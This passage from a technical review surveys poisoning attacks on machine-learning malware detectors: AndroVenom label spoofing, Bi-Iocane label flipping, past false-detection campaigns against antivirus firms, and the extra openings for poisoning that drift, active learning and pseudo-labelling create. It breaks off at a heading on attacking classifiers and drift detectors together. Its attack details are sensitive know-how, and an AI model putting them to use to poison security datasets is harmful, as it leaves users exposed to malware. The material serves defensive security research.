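In a second test, the researchers installed 19,067 altered apps on emulated phones with nine antivirus products and no internet connection. Each app was flagged by at least one product. This shows that the effect does not depend on VirusTotal, though a single flag would not meet any of the three thresholds.

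### Missed malware

Lan and colleagues simulated the poisoning to avoid filling VirusTotal with thousands of misleading files. They took 20,329 malicious apps from 196 families and 20,769 harmless ones from the Play store, all from 2022 and 2023, and changed the labels of some harmless training apps to "malicious". This is a fair substitute for the real attack because the feature vectors would be the same either way, but it assumes that every poisoned app gets enough votes and that the dataset builder collects it.

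The experiment was repeated with ten random splits, each using 80% of the apps for training. Poisoning 1% of the training set meant mislabelling 328 apps. The table shows average recall when the detector's own threshold allows a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Features and model | No poisoning | 1% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% | 23.4% |
| Drebin, gradient boosting | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% | 71.8% |
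| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% | 56.4% | 50.1% | 40.8% |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% | 56.2% |

Lan and colleagues summarise the effect as a 15% loss of performance at a poisoning rate of 1%, when few false positives are allowed, but none of their detailed results matches that figure. In the table, the loss at 1% poisoning ranges from 1.3 to 11.6 percentage points. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 apps, the neural network lost 20.4 points and the other two models lost between 5 and 6. When the detectors could raise false alarms on 1% of harmless apps, poisoning 1% of the large training set reduced performance by at most 2 points.

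The results at a 0.1% false-positive rate are also noisy. Each test set held about 4,150 harmless apps, so that rate allows only about four false positives, and a few unusual apps can shift the threshold. The neural network's recall had a standard deviation of 13.5 points across splits, which is larger than the drop in recall at 1% poisoning. The decline is much clearer at higher poisoning rates.

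A strict limit on false alarms probably makes the attack more effective. The mislabelled apps teach the model to give similar harmless apps higher malware scores. To keep the false-positive rate at 0.1%, the operator must raise the detector's threshold above those scores, which lets malware with middling scores through. An operator who instead sets the threshold to catch 95% of malware gets more false alarms. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the false-positive rate rose from 1.7% to 6.0% for the linear model and from 2.1% to 11.1% for the neural network, but only from 0.6% to 1.4% for gradient boosting.

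### False alarms for one chosen app

The second version of AndroVenom targets one harmless app. Near-copies of the app enter the training set labeled as malware, so that the detector later flags the original. A competitor could use this to damage a developer's reputation, or a government to suppress an app.

Lan and colleagues targeted one popular video app. When five near-copies of it made up 0.015% of the training set, the linear model, MaMaDroid, MalScan and the gradient-boosting model flagged the genuine app in every run at a false-positive rate of 1%. The neural network flagged it in 80% of runs. Overall recall hardly changed.

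The results depended heavily on the detector's threshold. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the linear model never flagged the app, even with 1,000 copies. Gradient boosting flagged it in 30% of runs with ten copies and 80% with 100. Five copies still gave the attack success rates of 90% against MaMaDroid and 80% against MalScan. The "handful of apps" result therefore holds for some detectors and settings, and for only one target.

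The result also comes from edited feature vectors. For Drebin, each copy had one extra feature, which a developer can usually add to a real app. For MaMaDroid, the researchers describe raising one transition probability by 0.1. The probabilities of transitions from the same name must add up to 1, so the others have to fall. If the researchers did not adjust them, no app could produce those vectors. Copies made as real apps might still work, but the experiment does not test them.

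### A filter that looks at neighbours

Lan and colleagues tested one defence, Deep k-NN, which looks for training examples whose labels disagree with those of their *k* nearest neighbours in feature space. A harmless app mislabelled as malware should stand out because most apps near it are labelled "harmless".

The next table gives the results for *k* = 11 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The recall figures show how much the filter lowers recall on unpoisoned data. The last two columns show how often the detector flagged the target app after training with 100 near-copies.

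| Features and model | Recall, no filter | Recall, filter | Target flagged, no filter | Target flagged, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear | 57.0% | 60.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Drebin, gradient boosting | 88.2% | 72.6% | 80% | 0% |
| Drebin, neural network | 51.9% | 57.0% | 30% | 80% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 58.9% | 12.1% | 100% | 0% |
| MalScan, random forest | 66.8% | 14.3% | 100% | 0% |

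The filter protected the target app in three cases, but it severely weakened malware detection. A MaMaDroid detector caught only 12% of malware, and it may have stopped flagging the target because it flagged so few apps overall. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter hardly helped, and all five detectors still flagged the target in at least 90% of runs. Against the untargeted attack at a poisoning rate of 10%, the filter raised the neural network's recall by about 20 points and lowered gradient boosting's recall by about as much.

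The filter has trouble catching the 100 copies because they are each other's nearest neighbours and are all labelled malicious. Five copies might be easier to catch, because each would have only four other copies among its 11 neighbours and harmless apps could form the majority. The published defence results do not cover that case.

Two simpler checks might take less effort. Lan and colleagues suggest looking for apps with nearly identical features but conflicting labels, which would include the genuine app and its spoofed copies. They also note that altering an app invalidates its developer's digital signature, so antivirus companies could keep a list of trusted signatures. Such a list would protect well-known apps better than those of small developers. Extractors could also start reading resource files, since AndroVenom depends on them ignoring those files.

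### Changing labels without a blind spot

Closing that blind spot would not stop Bi-Iocane, the attack that Yang and colleagues published in September 2026. The attack concerns Windows executables, and the researchers did not test whether it also works with Android apps. It is relevant here because Android datasets get their labels the same way.

Antivirus engines often classify a file by short, specific fragments, whereas a learned detector usually summarises much more of the file. A very small change can therefore reverse an engine's verdict while barely changing the feature vector, so that φ(*z*′) ≈ φ(*z*). For example, if a feature records the share of a file's bytes that have a certain value, changing 100 bytes in a file of 1 million bytes alters that share by at most 0.01 percentage points. The attacker does not need to know which features the detector uses, as long as they are not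 sensitive to such small changes.

Bi-Iocane can get harmless programs labeled malicious, as AndroVenom does, but it can also get malware labeled harmless. A detector trained on this altered malware learns to accept the original.

For the main experiment, Yang and colleagues ran 13 antivirus engines on their own computers. Changes to malware files led each engine to label an average of 91% of them harmless. For ten of the engines, changes to harmless files got an average of 86% labeled malicious, but the researchers found no effective change for the other three. They then combined all 13 engines into a small imitation of VirusTotal, which labeled a file malicious if any engine did. Getting a harmless program labeled malicious therefore required only one engine to flag it, while disguising malware required all 13 to accept it.

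The researchers trained eight detectors on files with these labels. Some read raw bytes, and others used file structure, instruction sequences, call graphs or images. The targets were 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs. With 100 poisoned files per target, or 0.06% of the training set, the detectors misclassified an average of 92.08% of the original targets. With five files per target, the average was 56.25%. The average drop in F1 score on ordinary files never exceeded 0.15 points.

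The 0.06% figure applies to each target. The researchers poisoned all 60 targets at once, so the training data for the models behind the 92.08% average included about 6,000 poisoned files, or 3.7% of the total. In two separate tests, one with a single malicious target and the other with a single harmless one, 100 poisoned files were enough to mislead all eight detectors.

Yang and colleagues tried six defences. The most effective on average, which filters out training examples with unusual loss values, still left the attack with a success rate of 82.14%. It worked much better for one image-based detector, cutting the success rate from 100% to 55%. Five of the defences removed the 5% of files they ranked most suspicious in each class. That was more than 4,000 files per class, enough to include all of the roughly 3,000 poisoned ones, but the defences ranked too many ordinary files as more suspicious.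 The researchers did not report how much the defences reduced accuracy on ordinary files.

### What VirusTotal confirmed

Yang and colleagues also submitted 60 altered programs to VirusTotal. For the 30 harmless programs, the average number of malicious votes rose from 0 to 25.9, enough for a malicious label under every threshold mentioned earlier. For the 30 malicious programs, it fell from 52.4 to 29.4, so they would still have been labeled malicious. On the real service, Bi-Iocane therefore succeeded only in making harmless programs look malicious.

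| Step | AndroVenom (Android) | Bi-Iocane (Windows) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless file gets a malicious label | Confirmed on VirusTotal, if the threshold is not too high | Confirmed on VirusTotal |
| Malware gets a harmless label | Not attempted | Only with the 13 local engines |
| A dataset builder collects the file | Assumed | Assumed |
| The detector learns the wrong label | Simulated by changing labels | Simulated with labels from the local engines |

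A different threshold would not solve the problem, because the altered harmless programs averaged 25.9 votes and the altered malware averaged 29.4. A threshold high enough to exclude most of those harmless programs would also exclude much of the altered malware, as well as unaltered malware that few engines detect.

Yang and colleagues recommend that dataset builders treat the vote count as one piece of evidence among several. Builders could limit the number or weight of near-identical files, since the attack relies on many variants of each target. They could also run or manually inspect files whose vote count lies near the threshold or has changed abruptly. Running the files should expose some of the poisoned ones, because a file does not have to work to poison the training data.

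### Label manipulation outside the laboratory

MITRE, a US non-profit, includes the ransomware incident from the first section in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In that incident, somebody flooded a file-sharing platform with variants of one ransomware family. MITRE dates the incident to 2020 and lists the culprit as unknown. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of the family. The samples' code was 74% to 98% similar, and all the samples had the same compilation time.

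The ATLAS entry also describes the files as poisoning the data used to train classifiers, but it lists no references and no measurements of any classifier before and after the incident. The incident is therefore evidence that labels were misleading, but not that any classifier became less accurate.

Microsoft describes an earlier attack in more detail in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013). On 6 March 2013, somebody fed its automated systems hundreds of harmless files containing fragments of antivirus detection patterns. The systems then produced detections that also matched genuine software. The next day, Microsoft's antivirus product began to flag a printer installer and two other harmless programs as malware. Microsoft says it corrected the error within eight hours, but hundreds of thousands of customers were affected.

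The attacks continued. Batchelder and Jia (2013) count about 300 altered harmless files that spring and about 2,000 meaningless ones from late April onwards in their slides, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*. The files reached the companies through VirusTotal, and many companies passed them on and created detections for them. Two of the files ended up in the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that rates antivirus products. This is the strongest evidence that label manipulation has harmed real users. But the damaged system generated signatures automatically, and neither account describes a classifier trained on the files.

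Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. In *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, Menn (2015) reported for Reuters that two anonymous former Kaspersky Lab employees alleged the company had spent more than ten years tricking competitors, including Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into flagging harmless files. They said it did this most actively between 2009 and 2013, partly to punish companies that copied its detections. They declined to give details of any specific attack, and Reuters stated that it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident.

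Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It described its 2010 experiment as a one-time test that it had made public, and said that an unknown party had caused false detections in its own products in 2012. The chief executive of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, also doubted the allegations. He told KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, that his company had run a similar experiment, sending slightly altered harmless files to a testing laboratory and saying openly that they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged the files at first, and half of the products did so a week later.

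The Reuters report is therefore weak evidence about Kaspersky but better evidence that such attacks happened, because executives at several companies described them on the record. AVG's former technology chief said waves of bad samples arrived about four times a year for roughly four years and stopped after the company added filters and improved its engine. Microsoft began to detect altered harmless files automatically, stopped giving files extra weight just because other companies had flagged them, and required companies sharing samples to declare where they had obtained them. Thirteen years later, Yang and colleagues recommended that dataset builders also record where samples come from and distinguish public submissions from trusted collections.

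## Retraining Android detectors as apps change

An Android detector that is trained only once soon becomes outdated. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained one on a year of apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months of use. Without retraining, a detector missed an average of 38% of malware over seven years. A detector's owner therefore has to keep adding new apps to the training data, and each round of retraining gives label spoofing and other kinds of poisoning another chance to affect it. How the owner chooses and labels the new apps determines what an attacker can do with them.

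### Testing detectors in order of time

In *TESSERACT* (2019), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues set out three rules for measuring how a detector ages:

- all training apps must be older than all test apps;
- the harmless and malicious apps in each test period must both date from that period;
- the test data must contain a realistic share of malware, about 10% for Android.

A random split breaks the first rule. If a malware family first appears in November, some of its apps land in the training set and others in the test set, so the detector rarely has to recognise a family it has never seen.

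Breaking the second rule lets a detector succeed by estimating an app's age. If the malware dates from 2012 and the harmless apps from 2016, any function that Android introduced in 2015 becomes a sign of a harmless app.

The third rule is needed because precision depends on how common malware is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of harmless apps. If 500 of 1,000 test apps are malicious, it raises 450 correct alarms and 10 false ones, for an F1 of 0.94. If only 100 are malicious, it raises 90 correct alarms and 18 false ones, and its F1 drops to 0.87.

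### How far the scores fall

In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in ML-Based Android Malware Detection*, Sabbah, Jarrar and colleagues (2025) compared tests that ignore the apps' dates with tests that account for them. Their main dataset, KronoDroid, covers 2008 to 2020. When they ignored the dates, a random forest reached 98% accuracy with static features, 94% with dynamic features and 98% with both. When they trained on some years and tested on others, every feature type lost accuracy, and dynamic features lost more than static ones. After training on apps from 2008 to 2014, static features gave 95% accuracy and dynamic features 76%. Using both together did not stop the decline. More than half of the apps that the dataset's creators ran on real phones are malicious, so these tests break the third rule and probably overstate the detectors' accuracy.

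A second dataset, with apps from 2019 to 2023, has the opposite problem. A gradient-boosting model that read API calls as text was trained on the first four years and tested on the fifth. It reached 96% accuracy, but its F1 was only 0.49. Of the 939 test apps from 2023, 32 were malicious. A detector that labelled every app harmless would have reached 97% accuracy and an F1 of 0.49, averaged over the two classes.

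Sabbah and colleagues also gave two general-purpose language models 30 labelled examples each. One, Exaone, had a median F1 close to 1 on apps run in emulators. However, there were only ten apps for each test year, and results were weaker in some years when the test was repeated with 20 apps.

For *McNdroid*, the largest of these measurements, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. For each app they computed Drebin-style static features, dynamic features from VirusTotal's test environment, and call-graph features. They trained detectors on 2013 apps only. The table gives average F1 scores for one gradient-boosting model.

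| Features | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.916 | 0.403 | 0.357 |
| Dynamic | 0.852 | 0.347 | 0.253 |
| Call graph | 0.915 | 0.326 | 0.298 |
| Best combination | 0.926 | 0.397 | 0.479 |

The later scores vary widely, with standard deviations of 18 to 32 points across years and repeated runs. The last row is also somewhat optimistic, because Kamol and colleagues chose the best way of combining features separately for each period. Still, the drop after 2014 is far too large for either problem to explain.

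Part of the drop may come from an outdated alarm threshold. In 2018–2025, the static detector still had an AUC of 0.84, so it usually gave malware higher scores than harmless apps. A detector can rank apps fairly well and still have a poor F1 if its threshold suits scores from 2013. Resetting the threshold would take fewer labels than retraining, but it could not restore the detector's 2014 AUC of 0.98.

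### Why old features stop working

An extractor with a fixed vocabulary ignores whatever Android adds later. Kamol and colleagues found 501,525 distinct strings in their 2013 training apps and kept the 2,390 that varied enough to be useful. If a 2020 app requests one permission from 2013 and three newer ones, its vector records only the 2013 permission. Two apps that differ only in their use of newer functions get identical vectors, so retraining can't separate them unless the defender also updates the vocabulary.

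Google also withdraws or restricts old features. Sabbah and colleagues give the example of permissions for text messages and call logs in Android 9. A detector may have given such a permission a large weight, and that weight becomes useless once apps stop requesting the permission. Obfuscation has a similar effect when malware developers hide calls in their code that detectors used to recognize. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Active Learning*, new malware families are rare, but developers keep producing variants of the existing ones.

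Updating the vocabulary is probably not enough to counter drift. Chen and colleagues cite a study from the same period in which adding new features helped little. Updating would also give attackers new material for triggers, since strings that the extractor used to ignore could now affect the model. The filter that Kamol and colleagues used limits this risk by dropping any string that appears in fewer than about one in 1,000 training apps. An attacker who supplies less than 0.1% of the apps could not get an invented string into the vocabulary, but could still build a trigger from common strings.

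It is less clear whether harmless or malicious apps change more. Kamol and colleagues found larger changes in the features of harmless apps, especially in their call graphs. *ADAPT* reports that its models lost more confidence on malware than on harmless apps. Both can be true, because harmless apps can change a lot without affecting the detector's verdict, while a few changes may be enough to make malware look harmless.

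### Retraining on everything new

The simplest remedy is to add all new apps to the training set at regular intervals. The apps come from app stores and file-scanning services, and their labels usually come from antivirus votes, so an app can enter the training data without anyone examining it. Kamol and colleagues required votes from only four engines to label an app malicious, so the average harmless app altered by AndroVenom would be labeled malware.

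Training on more years of data does not always make a detector more accurate. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), which also used KronoDroid, compared training on a single year with training on all years up to that point. For apps run on real phones, average accuracy rose slightly with static features, from 86.1% to 87.4%, but fell with dynamic features, from 78.2% to 69.3%. The averages may cover different pairs of training and test years, so the comparison is rough. The researchers suggest that old samples can dilute what a model learns from new ones. Training on only the last three years did not help much either, with accuracies of 86.0% for static features and 68.8% for dynamic features.

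### Asking experts about a few apps

Chen and colleagues built their active-learning system from two networks. An encoder turns each app's Drebin features into a shorter vector, and a classifier uses that vector to classify the app as malicious or harmless. Training moves the vectors of apps from the same malware family as close together as possible. The target distance is at most *m* between two harmless apps or between malware from different families, and at least 2*m* between a harmless app and a malicious one. A new malware family should then end up near other malware, even before anyone has labelled it.

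Each month, the system classifies the new apps and compares each one with its nearest neighbours in the training data. If *d* is the distance to a neighbour, the app's uncertainty score is

the average of max(0, *d* − *m*) over neighbours that share its predicted label

\+ the average of max(0, 2*m* − *d*) over the other neighbours

\+ λ times the classifier's own uncertainty.

Suppose *m* is 0.5 and the model calls a new app harmless. Harmless neighbours at a distance of 0.4 add nothing to the score. Malicious neighbours at a distance of 0.3 add 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, because they are much too close to an app the model calls harmless. The system sends the highest-scoring apps to an analyst, adds them to the training set with the analyst's labels, and continues training the network.

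The table shows average results on two datasets, both with nine harmless apps for every malicious one.

| Labels per month | Malware missed, 2013–2018 | F1 | Malware missed, 2020–2021 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.2% | 0.892 | 27.7% | 0.799 |
| 100 | 13.7% | 0.904 | 27.4% | 0.801 |
| 200 | 9.4% | 0.927 | 27.7% | 0.805 |
| 400 | 7.8% | 0.935 | 21.5% | 0.858 |

With 200 labels a month, the best earlier method missed 14.1% of malware on the older dataset and 40.3% on the newer one. Results from June 2014 suggest that the improvement comes from which apps the new method selects for labelling. That month, both detectors missed every app from the Mecor ransomware family. The new method selected some of those apps for labelling, and its F1 recovered from 0.83 to 0.94 the next month. The earlier method selected none, and its F1 stayed low for the rest of the year.

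When Kamol and colleagues retested the method on their own data with 400 labels a month, its F1 with static features was 0.96 in 2014 and 0.71 in 2018–2025. That is about twice the score of the detectors that never retrained, but still a long way from the scores that made these detectors look ready for use. (CADE, an older method, managed only 0.21 in the later period.)

Chen and colleagues used later VirusTotal results in place of an analyst's answers, assuming that antivirus verdicts eventually converge on the truth. Their experiments therefore show how much correct labels help, but not how often a busy expert would supply them.

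### How selection can concentrate poison

The apps that reach the analyst come from the same uploads as before, so an attacker can still submit some of them. Suppose a company receives 4,000 apps a month, 20 of them (0.5%) poisoned apps from an attacker. If the company chose 200 apps at random for labelling, it would pick one poisoned app on average. If it instead chose the 200 most unusual apps and all 20 poisoned ones were among them, they would make up 10% of the selection.

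The poisoning rate of the whole training set is much lower, because the old data remains in it. In the next table, the company starts with 30,000 clean apps and the attacker submits 20 poisoned apps every month.

| Poisoned share | Retraining on all uploads | Retraining on the 200 selected |
|---|---|---|
| Of one month's new data | 0.5% | 10% |
| Of all training data after 1 month | 0.06% | 0.07% |
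| Of all training data after 12 months | 0.31% | 0.74% |

Selection hardly matters in the first month, but after a year it has more than doubled the attacker's share. The backdoors in *Jigsaw Puzzle* worked with poisoning rates of 0.1% to 0.2%, so either figure for the twelfth month would be concerning. The attacker's influence could also be larger than these shares indicate. Chen and colleagues continue training the old network instead of starting afresh so that the newest samples affect it most, and any poisoned apps among those samples would also have more effect.

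An analyst can prevent one kind of attack by opening an AndroVenom app, seeing that the malicious fragment sits unused among its resources, and labeling the app correctly. The simulated analyst is also partly protected, because Chen and colleagues' newer dataset includes only malware with more than 15 antivirus detections and harmless apps with none. The average AndroVenom app, with 13 detections, would have been excluded.

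Clean-label poisoning gets past the analyst because the poisoned apps really are harmless, so their labels are already correct. Chen and colleagues warn about this attack and consider defending active learning against poisoning an open problem.

The selector may even help the attacker, because it favours apps that lie between harmless and malicious ones. In the Windows tests of *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, harmless programs resembling malware were much better carriers for a blending trigger than randomly chosen ones. Nobody appears to have tested whether a selector for Android apps would pick such carriers.

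Selection could help the defender too. An analyst is more likely to notice an odd combination of permissions if it appears in 20 of 200 apps than if it appears in 20 of 4,000. But the analyst would have to compare the apps with each other, and labeling each one as harmless or malicious doesn't require that.

### Recovering from wrong labels

Some evidence suggests that active learning can repair a poisoned detector. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) mentions both the poisoning risk and active learning's potential to counter it. *The Impact of Active Learning on Availability Data Poisoning for Android Malware* (McFadden, Kan and colleagues, 2024) measures how long a repair takes.

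McFadden and colleagues switched the labels of 2% to 16% of a set of apps from 2014, trained detectors on the set, and tested them month by month on apps from 2015 to 2018. Each month, they gave the detectors correct labels for the apps classified with the least confidence. They counted a detector as recovered when its F1 came within a set margin of an unpoisoned detector's F1. With a margin of 0.05, recovery took nine months on average, and the recovery rate, which measures how stable the recovery is, was 70%. With no margin, the recovery rate was 42%.

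More poisoning delayed recovery, even when the detectors received many new labels. *RPAL*, an earlier poster on the same work (McFadden, Kan and colleagues, 2023), adds that the choice of features strongly affects recovery and that the detector with the best scores does not always recover best.

Nine months is a long time to run a damaged detector, and a backdoor would be harder to correct. In these tests, the wrong labels were all in the original training set, and every later label was correct and contradicted them. Correct new labels do much less against a backdoor, because ordinary apps rarely contain the full trigger. Thousands of correctly labelled apps could arrive without weakening it much. If 300 of the original 30,000 apps carry a trigger, adding 200 clean apps a month lowers the poisoning rate only from 1% to 0.93% in a year. The attacker in these tests also stopped after the first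 round of training. McFadden and colleagues list poisoning that continues over time, and attacks with real apps, as open questions.

### Letting the model label its own data

When a detector retrains on pseudo-labels, the new apps still come from outsiders, but the only check on the apps' labels is the model's own confidence.

The best-known failure is DroidEvolver, a set of linear models that updated itself using its own predictions as labels. In 2021, Kan and colleagues tested it with a realistic share of malware, and its performance collapsed without any attack. *ADAPT* attributes the collapse to self-poisoning, in which the model mislabels some apps, trains on them, becomes more confident in the mistake and then mislabels more apps of the same kind. Kan and colleagues built an improved version, but it also declined rapidly, again without an attack, when it had only pseudo-labels to learn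 from.

*ADAPT* tries to prevent this in several ways. It accepts a pseudo-label only if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold τ, with separate thresholds for harmless and malicious apps. Each month, it updates them by

τ_new = λμ + (1 − λ)τ,

where μ is the model's average confidence for that class in the new data. With τ = 0.70, μ = 0.60 and λ = 0.2, for example, the threshold falls to 0.68. This lets the system continue to learn from malware as the model becomes less sure of it. *ADAPT* also creates altered copies of training samples and keeps those that the current model still labels correctly. Finally, it trains on blends of two samples, which makes the model less overconfident.

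For gradient boosting, the tuned thresholds required 97% confidence to label an app harmless but only 70% to label it malicious. *ADAPT* therefore seldom mislabelled malware as harmless. It more often mislabelled harmless apps as malicious, especially after about four years without human labels.

The next table compares F1 scores for gradient boosting on two Android datasets. The second dataset uses APIGraph features, which group API calls with similar meanings so the features stay useful for longer as apps change.

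| Monthly update | Drebin features, 2020–2021 | APIGraph features, 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.449 | 0.665 |
| Pseudo-labels only | 0.571 | 0.732 |
| 50 human labels, chosen at random | 0.625 | 0.792 |
| 50 human labels, least certain apps | 0.813 | 0.887 |
| The same, plus pseudo-labels | 0.817 | 0.894 |

Retraining on pseudo-labels works clearly better than not retraining, but retraining on 50 well-chosen human labels a month works much better still. Adding pseudo-labels to those human labels gains less than one point. On the APIGraph data, pseudo-labels reduced the share of malware missed from 15.8% to 9.6%, but more than doubled the false-positive rate, from 0.36% to 0.79%.

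A high threshold for harmless apps makes it difficult to get malware accepted as harmless. It does little against clean-label poisoning, because an ordinary harmless app with a few added features may well pass it. The best poisoned app for an attacker depends on the remedy, since active learning picks apps the model is unsure about, while pseudo-labelling picks apps it classifies confidently. A system that uses both leaves out only the apps in between. *ADAPT* was not tested against deliberate poisoning and describes targeted attacks of this kind as an open challenge.

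### Evasion of ageing and adaptive detectors

Two studies from 2026 did attack detectors under drift, but with evasion, so their results say nothing directly about poisoned training data.

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* tested whether detectors become easier to evade as they age. The researchers used a simple substitute model to choose which features to change, up to nine of the 166 static features, then tried the altered vectors on seven other models. On average, the changes reversed 18% to 22% of previously correct verdicts. The detectors lost more accuracy on altered apps when the gap between training and test years was wider.

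Retraining helped only partly. For static features from real phones, training on all earlier years reduced the average loss of accuracy on altered apps from 9.6 points to 1.4, compared with a same-year test. Yet the attack reversed a larger share of correct verdicts after this retraining, 24% compared with 18%. Attacks on dynamic features almost never succeeded, but this is poor evidence that such features are secure, because the attacks could change each count by only one. The researchers also edited feature vectors without building any apps.

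*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tests AdvDA, a detector designed for drift, though for Windows programs. AdvDA learns from many old labelled files and a few new ones. One part is trained to distinguish old files from new by their internal features, and another adjusts those features until the first part can't tell them apart. What the model learned from old malware should then still apply to new malware.

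An attacker who knew the model fully and could edit its input features evaded the undefended detector every time. MalGuise, a more realistic attack that altered working programs and used only the detector's scores, succeeded 13% of the time. This gap is another reason to be wary of success rates measured by editing feature vectors.

Li and colleagues then retrained the detector on attacked examples. Their best defences reduced the two success rates to 3.2% and 5.1%, but each defence worked only against the kind of attack it had trained on. The defence against edited features needed attacked versions of both old and new files, whereas the defence against MalGuise needed only new ones. Adding old files to the MalGuise defence's training cut that attack's success a little further, to 3.2%, but malware detection fell by 32% to 44% and training took about 77 times as much computation.

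Li and colleagues assume that even their best-informed attacker cannot influence training. In practice, the few labelled new files that AdvDA uses to adapt would be an obvious target for poisoning. Some defenders also use a separate drift detector to decide which files need attention. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) point out in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that tests of malware classifiers cannot show whether a drift detector is safe, because it has a different purpose and uses different techniques.

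## Poisoning a classifier and its drift detector together

A defender can catch malware that fools the classifier by also running a drift detector, which sends unusual apps to an analyst whatever the classifier's verdict. Triggers often make an app unusual. For example, Severi and colleagues' rare-value triggers moved programs into parts of the feature space that contained no ordinary programs, and drift detectors are designed to detect such outliers. In August 2026, Yang, Lie and Papernot tested how well this protection works with two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent, which use different measures of how unusual an app is.

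### CADE and the distance from a class centre

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, wanted to measure how far a new sample lies from the classes in the training data. Distances between raw feature vectors are a poor guide, because with thousands of features nearly every sample is far from every other. CADE therefore trains an autoencoder that compresses each vector *x* into a short embedding, and minimises

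average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × average of [(1 − *y*)·*d*² + *y*·max(0, *m* − *d*)²].

The reconstruction loss, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², compares the vector with the autoencoder's reproduction of it, so the embedding has to preserve detail. The contrastive loss, in square brackets, applies to pairs of samples whose embeddings are a distance *d* apart, with *y* = 0 for a pair from the same class and *y* = 1 for different classes. It pulls samples of the same class together and pushes samples of different classes apart until the distance between them is at least *m*. With *m* = 10, two harmless apps at a distance of 4 add 16 to the loss, and a harmless app and a malicious app at that distance add 36.

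After training, CADE averages the embeddings of each class to find its centre. A new sample at distance *d*ᵢ from the centre of class *i* gets the score

*A*ᵢ = |*d*ᵢ − median*ᵢ*| / MAD*ᵢ*.

Here median*ᵢ* is the median distance of the class's training samples from their centre, and MAD*ᵢ* is 1.4826 times the median absolute difference between those distances and median*ᵢ*. The sample's final score is its lowest *A*ᵢ across all classes, and CADE treats a score above 3.5 as drift.

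Suppose five harmless apps lie 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 from their centre. The median distance is 1.0, the median difference from it is 0.1, and MAD is about 0.148. A new app at a distance of 1.4 scores 0.4 / 0.148 = 2.7 and counts as ordinary. One at 2.0 scores 6.7 and counts as drifted unless it fits the malware class better. An app only 0.2 from the centre scores 5.4, because the formula also gives high scores to samples that are closer than usual.

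CADE's developers mainly tested whether it could detect new classes. For Android, they took 3,317 malicious apps from eight families in the Drebin data, withheld one family at a time from training, and checked whether CADE flagged it as drift. For network intrusions, they did the same with three attack types in the 2018 CIC dataset, alongside harmless traffic. CADE's average F1 was 0.96 in both tests. An autoencoder without the contrastive loss scored 0.72 on Android and 0.74 on network traffic, so the labels used in training helped. CADE's false alarms included new variants of known families, which an analyst might want to see anyway.

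These tests are easier than CADE's task in a malware detector with only two classes, harmless and malicious. There, CADE compares new malware with a single centre for all malware instead of a centre for each family, and harmless apps drift too.

### Transcendent and the fit to a class

*Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) took a statistical approach, which *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) developed into Transcendent. The approach uses a p-value from conformal prediction, a method that guarantees an error rate for predictions as long as new data resembles the old. An app's p-value for a class is the share of the class's known examples that fit the class no better than the app does. If 32 of 100 known harmless apps fit the harmless class no better than the app does, its p-value for that class is 0.32.

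The detector derives two numbers from the p-values. Credibility is the p-value for the class that the classifier predicted, and confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class. In an example from Barbero and colleagues, the p-values for two classes are 0.32 and 0.08. If the classifier predicts the first class, credibility is 0.32 and confidence is 0.92. Low credibility means the app fits poorly even in its predicted class, which suggests drift. Yang, Lie and Papernot multiply the two numbers, which gives 0.29 here, and treat the apps with the lowest products as the most drifted.

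The original Transcend had to train a new classifier for every training example. Barbero and colleagues estimated that this would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data, while the versions in their own system, Transcendent, needed between 11.5 and 46 hours. They trained Drebin's classifier on AndroZoo apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years, where its F1 averaged 0.48. When the most accurate version of Transcendent withheld doubtful verdicts, the F1 of the remaining verdicts was 0.95. Analysts would have had to handle the withheld apps, which averaged about 26 a day.

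The two groups disagree about which detector is better. In CADE's original tests, Transcend's F1 was 0.80 on Android and 0.65 on network traffic, where its results varied widely between attacks. Barbero and colleagues object that CADE's developers chose an arbitrary measure of fit and left out Transcend's thresholds. They also criticise Transcend's original experiment, which simulated drift by merging two Android datasets, Drebin and Marvin. The sudden difference between the datasets was much larger than natural drift and so easier to detect.

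That criticism also applies to CADE's one test with harmless and malicious Android apps, which used the same two datasets. CADE's developers retrained a classifier on 100 additional apps selected by CADE, using the dataset's labels in place of an expert's, and the classifier's F1 on Marvin rose from 0.70 to 0.91. With 100 apps selected by Transcend, F1 reached only 0.71. The gain with CADE would probably be smaller under gradual drift.

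### An attack on both models

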